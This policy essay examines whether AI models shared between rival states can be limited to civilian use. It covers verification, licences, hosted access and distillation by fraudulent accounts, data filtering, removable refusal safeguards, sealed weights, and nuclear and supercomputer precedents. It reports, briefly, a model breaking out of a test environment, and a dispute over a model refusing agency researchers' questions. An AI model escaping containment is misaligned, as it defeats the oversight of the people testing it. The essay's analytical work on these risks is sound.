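One way to tell is to have the developer prove what a training run contained. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors only a fingerprint of each copy, so that it can't change the copies later. The inspectors pick some intervals at random. For each one, a separate computer repeats the training from one copy to the next with the data that the developer declared, and compares the result. If the developer had cheated in 5% of the intervals and the inspectors checked 50, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Identical training runs can give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison has to allow some error.

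The training could be repeated on a sealed computer that both sides had examined, and the inspectors would learn only whether the run had passed. That would protect the secrets, but as with any shared checking tool, each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the computer. The test would also have to judge whether the training data were civilian, and an automatic filter would make the same kinds of mistakes with the data as with logs.

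Some recent chips can sign a statement of which program and model they have loaded. An outsider can compare that statement with an approved list without reading any user's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could also limit how many others they connect to. A limit of a few hundred would obstruct a frontier training run but would leave enough chips to run a shared model or tune it on military documents.

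If neither side trusts the other's chips, inspectors could attach their own devices to the cables connecting the chips. Training on thousands of chips creates heavy, regular traffic, while answering users' questions creates much less. Inspectors could therefore detect training at a site declared for answering questions, but they couldn't tell whose questions the site was answering.

Engineers usually know whether their customer is a hospital or a missile brigade, which the hardware doesn't record. On-site inspectors would therefore want to interview staff, and a treaty could protect whistleblowers. Testimony is the most direct evidence of purpose available, but it is also the easiest for a government to suppress. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project to American inspectors would risk prison.

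Of these methods, only location checks are close to routine use. Confidential checks on the computations run on thousands of chips still need substantial research, and no two rival governments are publicly known to have tried them on each other's data centres.

A supplier could make civilian and military use easier to tell apart by keeping the shared model out of the wider economy. The recipient might run it in one dedicated building, with a short list of civilian customers and no connection to other networks. Inspectors would see only those customers' work, much as IAEA inspectors see only nuclear plants. But the recipient would get much less from a model that most of its companies couldn't use, and the arrangement would fail if a single copy of the weights left the building.

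For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest setting rules for behaviour instead of capabilities. A deal could forbid attacks on power grids, for example, without limiting who uses the model, and the supplier would watch for attacks. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state could respond only after the damage is done. It would also have to trace an attack to the shared model. If the model helped planning staff work faster or analysts read more foreign documents, they might never do anything that the supplier could trace to it.

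## Can limits on use be built into what is shared?

A supplier that can't see how a recipient uses a model could try to make military use difficult from the start. It could ban that use in a contract, keep the model on its own computers, leave certain knowledge out of the model's training, add safeguards to the weights before handing them over, or lock the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware. A determined recipient can remove some of these limits on its own, but it can get around others only by deceiving the supplier or breaking into a machine.

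### Licence terms

A licence is a contract that sets out what the holder of a model may do with it. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, warfare and espionage. Anyone who passed on a model had to include the licence terms. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence, and the user had to delete the model. Courts in California had jurisdiction over disputes.

A licence can restrain a company with customers or offices abroad because a court there can fine it, but an army has much less to fear from foreign courts. After Chinese military researchers built the ChatBIT chatbot on Llama, Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Meta is not known to have sued, and a Californian judgment would have had little effect on the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. Meta also had no way to make the researchers delete their copy or to find out how many copies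 existed.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model under a licence that forbade any military use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. PLA units began asking for DeepSeek-based systems soon afterwards. Those that chose R1 broke no terms, and there is no public sign that DeepSeek objected to any of them. A Chinese company would be unlikely to sue the PLA anyway.

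Some leading developers no longer try to restrict use this way. OpenAI released gpt-oss, which the EdgeRunner team adapted for soldiers, under a standard licence with no ban on military use. Meta kept its ban but made an exception for the American armed forces.

A licence is still useful for defining what counts as a breach. A supplier that finds a breach can close the customer's account if it hosts the model, but can only complain if it has shared the weights.

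### Hosted access and customer checks

A supplier that runs the model itself can check who its customers are, block certain questions and look for suspicious patterns over time. The recipient can't switch these checks off, but it can lie about who is asking and why.

Suppliers restrict access most tightly to the models that are best at cyberattacks. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although seven Chinese companies had targeted models it sells openly. It is hard for a fake customer to get onto a list short enough for staff to check by hand. But a list that short would be little use to a country whose hospitals and factories all want the model.

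The American companies disagree about whom to exclude from their ordinary models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, because American export controls restrict exports to particular organisations and places, and Singapore isn't one of those places.

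OpenAI defended the sales by arguing that nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) reported that Google said geographic limits were not enough by themselves, and that OpenAI had suspended some users affiliated with Alibaba. The sales show that a supplier's checks can stop at a subsidiary's address even when the supplier's own government has publicly accused the parent company, but they don't show that any military unit used the models.

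Anthropic's stricter rule didn't keep Alibaba out either. Anthropic admitted that its ban was hard to enforce, the Ukrainian news site Економічна правда reported in *OpenAI і Google продавали ШІ китайським компаніям із чорного списку Пентагону*. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic traced more than 151 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to Alibaba, which it said was using thousands of fraudulent accounts. A supplier that sells openly to a company knows which account belongs to it, but after a ban the supplier has to work out which apparently unrelated customers are the company in disguise.

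Checks on direct customers also miss whoever is behind them. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had been quietly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic is right about the customer, an American model did a small amount of surveillance work for the Chinese military, though neither Anthropic nor the customer had agreed to work with the other.

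Even a supplier that knows its customer may not be able to tell from a request what the work is for. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to state institutions of adversary countries, and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also help a weapons programme. In one case, Claude took about an hour to draft a laboratory's grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The application proposed weakening a virus, and the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic's filters let it through because they target known weapons and the proposal was to make a virus less dangerous.

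Filters seem to work better when they have a clear target. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains, for example, used only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimated that the models' help was mostly clerical. It concluded that filters alone can't separate good from bad intentions in advanced biology, and that only approved users should have access to the strongest biological abilities. Filters would have the same limit in a sharing deal on civilian-only terms. A supplier could block questions about making a nerve agent, but a question about scheduling trucks is the same whether they carry vegetables or artillery shells.

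### Defences against distillation

A customer with only hosted access to a model can still train its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax sent over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

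The counts for five companies in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million.

| Company | Period | Exchanges traced by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

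That is about twelve times the February figure, but distillation may not have grown as much. The new count covers more companies, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting them. It also includes requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed for their own customers, and the answers may not all have become training data. The count leaves out SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which set up a shell company that resold access to American models. Anthropic thinks MiniMax did this to collect the conversations. A supplier that watches only its own accounts may not notice either practice.

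Outsiders can't check these figures. Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted, so the findings support a policy it already wanted. But Lin reports that OpenAI says it disrupted a similar effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes.

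When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them at once. It can demand proof of identity from users whose activity looks suspicious, and it shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that there was no immediate "silver bullet" (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

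The best sign that these defences can work is a campaign by Zhipu, which wanted a strong model's cyber skills for its own model, GLM-5.3. It first tried Claude Fable, which was Anthropic's strongest openly available model at the time, and gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way. Its staff then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged them less well protected. A government that wanted to deny a rival these skills would therefore need all its companies to protect their models equally well.

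There is also some evidence that the defences now slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that DeepSeek was struggling with them. It put the Chinese lag behind the American frontier at three to six months in September and suggested that it could grow to nine.

The American restriction on rented chips came at almost the same time as the defences, so the effect of the defences is hard to isolate. DeepSeek depends less than Moonshot on chips rented abroad, so the restriction would explain less of any slowdown in its work. But DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips, which could cause delays.

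A government deal would avoid some of these problems because the supplier would know the recipient, but detecting distillation would still be hard. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A hospital system with 100,000 staff each asking 30 questions a day would send about as many. A cap low enough to prevent distillation on that scale would also block the hospitals' normal use. The supplier would have to judge by the content of the questions instead, and a recipient could mix training questions with real ones.

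### Leaving abilities out

A supplier could remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model's weights hold little about it for the recipient to unlock.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on the whole collection of text and others on a version from which they had removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. To find these documents, they searched for a list of telltale terms, then used a small trained model to select which of the matches to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models trained on the filtered text did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

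Researchers took models whose training data had been filtered to remove information about biological threats, and tried to restore that knowledge by training them on as much as 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added protection after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it was included in the question or the model could look it up with a search tool.

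This is the strongest published result for any built-in limit, but it falls far short of showing that one could stop an army. Assuming six operations per weight for each token, the largest attack in the test took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours on one H100 chip. A state laboratory could use thousands of times as much computing, along with its own secret documents. The models tested were also about 400 times smaller than a three-trillion-weight frontier model, which might be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from related material.

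Filtering also suits biological weapons unusually well, because few civilian users would miss the removed documents. Most military work doesn't depend on a separate body of knowledge that could be removed in the same way. OpenAI removed some chemical, biological and nuclear material from the training data of gpt-oss, but the EdgeRunner team still turned the smaller version into an assistant for soldiers.

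### Chinese models with fewer attack skills

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the cyberattack skills of their recent models and improved the defensive ones. Tencent cut the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it early that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, so customers can't download or alter the full version.

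The changes followed a Chinese government proposal to control exports of such technology, which the commerce ministry published on 16 October as a draft list of 40 technologies. The plan would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could restrict "world-leading" models abroad. It was not yet in force, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). However, one requirement applied at once. Companies must register with the ministry before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

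Companies may have had other reasons. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the UK's AISI. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so it had probably begun the work before the ministry published its draft.

Ding and Anderson cite no test of how much attack skill the models lost, and it is unclear how the companies reduced it. If they removed attack material before training, the change may be fairly hard to reverse. If they only trained the finished models to refuse, users with the weights could undo that training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". The companies could also keep stronger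 versions in China, where the government might want them.

### Can coding skill survive without attack skill?

Programming skills overlap with cyberattack skills much more than medical knowledge overlaps with knowledge of biological weapons. To repair a flaw, a programmer usually has to understand how someone could exploit it. If a supplier removed every document that teaches this from a model's training data, the model would be worse at programming, and the recipient's hospitals would get less secure software.

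Some attack skills do seem to be separate, such as avoiding detection, at which Astra barely improved. Few civilian programmers need to hide malicious software or move unnoticed through someone else's network, so a supplier could probably remove material on those subjects without making the model much less useful to them. Claude Opus 4.6 was still better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, but it would be harder to base a limit on that gap. The gap closed in the next generation, apparently without anyone trying to close it, and nobody has shown how to keep it open.

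Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence that a company can cut attack skills without ruining a model. According to Tom's Hardware, it was still the leading Chinese model on an index of AI ability after the cuts. But the index covers much more than programming, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how the model would have scored without the cuts.

Distillation could also restore some of the removed skills. Anthropic says that in its own research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers became more capable in dangerous areas even when the answers had little to do with them, because it had picked up general reasoning. Anthropic hasn't published the details. If the finding is right, a supplier that removed training on attacks but left strong reasoning in place would slow the model's learning of attacks but not prevent it. That would still help against criminals, but a state with its own hackers could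 have them teach the model what it lacked.

### Safeguards in open weights

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can remove that training.

Researchers have tried to make such safeguards survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported protection that lasted for hundreds of training steps, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that modest changes to the tests could make the protection look much weaker, and warned that it is easy to overestimate the durability of such safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Their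 filtered models withstood up to 10,000, which suggests that removing the knowledge works better than teaching a model to withhold it.

Most of this research is meant to keep a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A safeguard against military use in general would be much harder to build, because the model would have to judge the user's purpose from the request alone. It would have to refuse to summarise a ship's maintenance log for a navy but agree to summarise one for a ferry company. A navy that removed the names and ranks from the log would probably get its summary without modifying the model's weights.

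Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that someone would try to turn the model to harmful ends, so it trained a version for biological and cyber tasks itself and tested how capable it was. That version was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a hosted service. A supplier considering whether to share weights could do the same for military tasks. The test would not limit how others used the model, but it would give the supplier a better idea of the capabilities it was sharing.

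### Sealed weights

A supplier could also place the model in the recipient's country without letting the recipient read its weights. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached a protected part of the chip, and the chip would run only software the supplier had approved. The recipient could query the model but couldn't copy it or tune it for military work.

Some companies already install their models on customers' hardware. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that customers can run in their own data centres, on Nvidia chips that protect both the weights and the customer's data. A bank, for example, can use it without sending its records to Google. OpenAI has installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. These customers have little reason to attack the equipment, and both sides are subject to courts they trust. No government is known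 to have put sealed frontier weights in a rival's territory.

A rival would have a strong reason to break into the hardware protecting the weights, and as much time as it needed. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to several recent secure processors could extract their secret keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The makers of such processors generally don't promise that they will withstand physical attacks. Later chips may be harder to open, but every chip a supplier sent would have to resist attack, since one successful attack would release the weights permanently.

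Guards could protect the chips better than encryption alone. In a proposed jointly run data centre, staff from both countries would control the doors, watch the machines and approve each software change. The plan's success would depend a lot on the location, because the host government could send in police and seize the machines. A site in a third country would reduce that risk if both sides trusted the host.

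The staff could also limit how much data leaves the building. A three-trillion-weight model takes up about 3,000 gigabytes, and an ordinary answer takes up about one kilobyte. If the centre gave 10 million answers a day and nothing else could leave, the limit would be 10 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used all of it would need 300 days to get the weights out. At a billion answers a day, the theft would take three days. A small service is therefore much easier to protect than one that a whole country uses. Such a limit would not stop a recipient from training another model on the answers.

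Sealing also doesn't determine who may use the model. The approved software could include a filter that blocked forbidden requests and reported only how many it blocked, which would protect patients' records from a foreign inspector. But the filter would make the same mistakes as any other, and the supplier couldn't look at the logs to correct those mistakes.

### Usefulness and assurance

The ratings in the table are judgements about a recipient like China.

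| Limit | Who could undo it | Usefulness to the recipient | Assurance to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms on weights | Any holder, by ignoring them | High | Almost none against an army, some against companies with business abroad |
| Hosted access with checks | The recipient, through false customers or distillation | High for daily civilian work, but the supplier can end it | Moderate: the supplier can act on what it notices |
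| Abilities left out | A holder of the weights, at a cost nobody has measured for a frontier model | High, except where civilians need the ability too | Moderate for biological weapons, low for most military work |
| Safeguards in open weights | Any competent holder | High | Low |
| Sealed weights | Someone who breaks the hardware or seizes the site | Moderate: private, but hard to expand or adapt | Perhaps high against copying, low against military questions |

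The limits in the table that leave the recipient the most freedom generally reassure the supplier least. Limits that reassure the supplier more generally reduce how far the recipient can rely on having the model much more than they reduce what the model can do.

Hosted access shows the problem most clearly, because the supplier's power to end the service is also the recipient's main reason to distrust it. Zhipu's parent company, Knowledge Atlas, complained in June 2026 that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable" and argued that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI at will (Fortune, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the risk to users is real. A hospital that rebuilt its work around a foreign model could lose access in a dispute over Taiwan. The two sides could agree on a notice period to reduce this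 risk, but six months' notice would let an army keep using the model while the hospital prepared.

Limiting what the model can do is different, because some capabilities are of no use to civilian recipients. A hospital doesn't need a model that can help make a virus more dangerous, so removing that knowledge reassures the supplier with almost no loss to the hospital. Weights trained on data with dangerous material filtered out are safer to share than weights protected only by refusals, and they are nearly as useful to civilians, so a supplier that relies on refusals alone gives up assurance without meeting any further civilian need.

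Removing a skill from a model harms civilian users more when its civilian and military uses overlap more. Civilians should lose little if a model isn't taught to hide malicious software, but a good deal if it can't find software flaws. The overlap is greatest for translation, summarizing and planning, which make up much of what an army would want from a general-purpose model. A supplier can't remove those skills and still have a model worth sharing.

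Hosting a model and filtering it offer more protection together than either does alone. If a supplier hosts a filtered model, a customer that distils it gets a copy that lacks the most dangerous knowledge, and the supplier can still close the account. A hospital would hardly notice the filtering. But a military headquarters could still use the model for paperwork through a civilian company, and Beijing would still depend on a service that Washington could switch off.

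## Do governments keep to civilian-only terms?

A supplier can't remove most military uses from the AI it shares, so it has to rely partly on the recipient's promise to use it only for civilian purposes. Governments have made such promises about nuclear reactors since the 1950s and about supercomputers since the 1980s. Some kept them for decades, while others broke them or interpreted them in ways the supplier hadn't intended.

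### India's "peaceful" explosion

In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as part of an aid programme. Abraham and Ramana quote a clause in which India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed to sustain its nuclear reactions. According to a State Department (1970) telegram, the 1960 contract reserved this water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

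Reactors turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. India extracted plutonium from the spent fuel of its CIRUS reactor and, on 18 May 1974, exploded a device made with it. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term sounded less odd then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosions for jobs such as freeing natural gas.

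India had made its reading of the agreements fairly clear before the test. In late 1970 the United States warned that a peaceful nuclear explosive was the same technology as a weapon, and that using CIRUS plutonium in one would break the heavy-water contract. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, reviewed India's public statements and found no deception in them, but noted that India did not accept the American interpretation of the contract.

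The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated and now admits it was testing a weapon design. In 1974, India could still argue that its test was peaceful because the contracts limited use to peaceful purposes without explicitly banning nuclear explosions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India refused to sign, closes this gap by forbidding its non-nuclear members to build any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Terms for AI would need to be just as specific. China could reasonably describe testing its own ministries' networks for flaws as civilian work, but its hackers could use the same exploits abroad. The terms would also have to say whether the police, the coast guard and a shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates count as civilian.

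India faced little outside scrutiny. The CIRUS reactor came with minimal safeguards, and around 1970 India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a White House that was preoccupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing and gave the Indian programme little attention. In August 1972, American intelligence agencies put the chance that India had already decided to test at "roughly even", but the test still surprised them.

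Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the test and ended it in May 1976, when talks on stricter safeguards failed, according to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation*, written for a campaign group. The Soviet Union then supplied the fuel and equipment that Canada had stopped sending. The test had more effect on the rules for other countries. The Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* recounts how a US initiative begun in 1974 created the group, whose members coordinate their conditions for nuclear exports.

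India's punishment did not last, even though India kept its weapons. Canada quietly resumed some cooperation in 1989, according to Martin. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group approved an American-led policy under which India separated its civilian and military facilities and opened the civilian ones to inspectors. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, reports that Canada signed a new cooperation agreement with India in 2010.

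### Does civilian nuclear aid lead to weapons?

We can't tell from one case whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, in which one state offered another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. From statistical tests on these data and case studies of India and Pakistan, he concluded that states that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He found the same effect for aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" aid does not exist.

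Part of the correlation could arise because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to sign civilian agreements. The kind of aid may matter too. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply to Fuhrmann. Kroenig's own research links the spread of weapons to a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which means bomb designs and the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. If sensitive assistance is the main cause, a supplier could share most civilian technology fairly safely by withholding a short list of items.

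*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counted power reactors instead of agreements. The table gives the yearly chance, between 1954 and 2000, that a country without a weapons programme would start one. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Civilian nuclear energy | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
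| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but 0.51% of 780 is only four countries. One of them was probably Iran, whose reactor project had stopped when its weapons programme began. Rich, industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with nuclear energy. A large industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. The effect of nuclear energy was not clearly different from zero in any of Miller's nine main statistical models.

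Miller acknowledges that so few countries started weapons programmes that the tests could miss a real effect. But the tests make a very large effect unlikely. They measure only the effect of nuclear power programmes, not of nuclear aid in general. Israel, for example, secretly built a reactor to produce plutonium with French help but had no energy programme, so it counts in the data as a country that sought weapons without nuclear energy.

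Miller attributes the weak link to two ways an energy programme restrains a government. It attracts attention from foreign companies, intelligence agencies and inspectors, who can all observe it. It also makes sanctions more costly. Thirty-one countries ran nuclear power programmes when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others had to import them.

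Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, since more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a country might gain trained scientists and a research reactor without depending on foreign fuel, which would increase its technical ability and leave its suppliers little to threaten it with.

In AI, weights and training know-how resemble the trained scientists, and hosted access resembles the fuel. The fuel comparison slightly understates the risk of hosted access, because a customer can distil a hosted model, whereas nobody can learn to make fuel rods by using them.

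### Technology in return for restraint

The NPT made civilian aid part of a bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted a treaty that only stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. States without such weapons objected to being permanently barred from having them while others were not, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text therefore promised members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to accept inspections of their civilian programmes.

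In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. They model two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI". The first state to reach it benefits permanently, and the other loses.

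In the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to win the final prize, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing research, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

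Paying the laggard to drop out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. Once the laggard stops, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard would expect this and rejoin the race shortly before that point, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so in many cases the two sides never reach a deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

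In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. When they cut the harm to the race's loser from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so the gap may now be too small for Beijing to accept the bargain, but nobody knows how many discoveries that gap represents.

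Stafford and Trager also model a laggard that can do research in secret. The bargain still holds under some conditions, for instance when transformative AI is probably far off and accidents would be damaging. But the game ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the leader never shares that discovery. The laggard has to accept in advance that it will lose, so the model is a better guide to the years before a breakthrough than to the breakthrough itself.

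The bargain in the model forbids the laggard to do research, but the laggard could keep every promise and still give the shared technology to its army. The NPT's bargain was stricter because it covered what members did with nuclear material. Its record is good but not perfect. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, since a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not tell inspectors about its reactors until 1992, by which time it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

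### Supercomputers with guards

Supercomputers are a closer precedent for AI, since the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. In the late 1980s the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for predicting the monsoon, though a less powerful one than India had asked for. India also set up a state centre to build its own supercomputers and had one working by 1991.

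US export regulations listed the conditions that officials could attach to such a sale. The buyer could use the machine only for the purposes named in the licence, and could not move it, resell it or change its users without permission. Security staff had to guard it around the clock, with the seller's representatives on site or on call to advise. The staff approved each user, issued the passwords, inspected the usage logs daily and kept them for at least a year. They could examine any program and stop it while it was running. The buyer also had to cooperate with visits by American officials.

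These conditions are stricter than anything an AI company now asks of an ordinary customer. They had some chance of working because there were few such machines, each used by a few scientists. As ordinary computers became faster, the controls covered machines that thousands of offices wanted, and Washington kept raising the speed above which a sale to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence. For civilian buyers, the limit rose from 7 billion operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. A fixed limit on the computing used to train an AI model could become outdated in the same way.

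Some computers reached military users anyway. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers, without a licence, to a Russian laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. It pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a $1 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer also reached a Chinese military institute in Changsha through a Hong Kong dealer, and China returned it in 1997 after Washington complained. A supplier could not be sure of recovering an AI model's weights this way, because the recipient could keep a copy.

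American officials seldom checked how buyers used the goods they had bought. In January 2004 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on dual-use exports of all kinds. From 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department made follow-up visits for about 6% of the licences it approved for countries of concern, including China. The auditors thought even these visits gave limited assurance, because officials often did not check whether the buyer was meeting the licence's conditions, many lacked the technical training to do so, and China restricted access to some sites. The results had little influence on later licences. A buyer who broke the terms was therefore unlikely to be caught and, if caught, might still be allowed to buy more.

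### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most detailed recent dispute over limits on military use of AI is between a government and a company from the same country. After signing a contract with Anthropic in July 2025, the Pentagon sought the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports the company's reasons, which were that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate Americans' rights. Anthropic did not object to intelligence analysis, operational planning or most other military work, so its terms were far looser than civilian-only terms.

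After the talks failed, events moved quickly:

- On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, which allows it to keep a company's products out of its contractors' work.
- On 3 March, Hegseth made the formal decision under two separate laws.
- By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems.
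- In late August, a federal judge in California ruled against the label under one of the laws. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, the judge called it "unlawful retaliation".
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one.

The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that the second law doesn't require bad motives, and did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during active operations could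 cost lives, and the court found this concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law did require malicious intent.

The court also gave weight to Anthropic's control over the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after installing it. The court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates.

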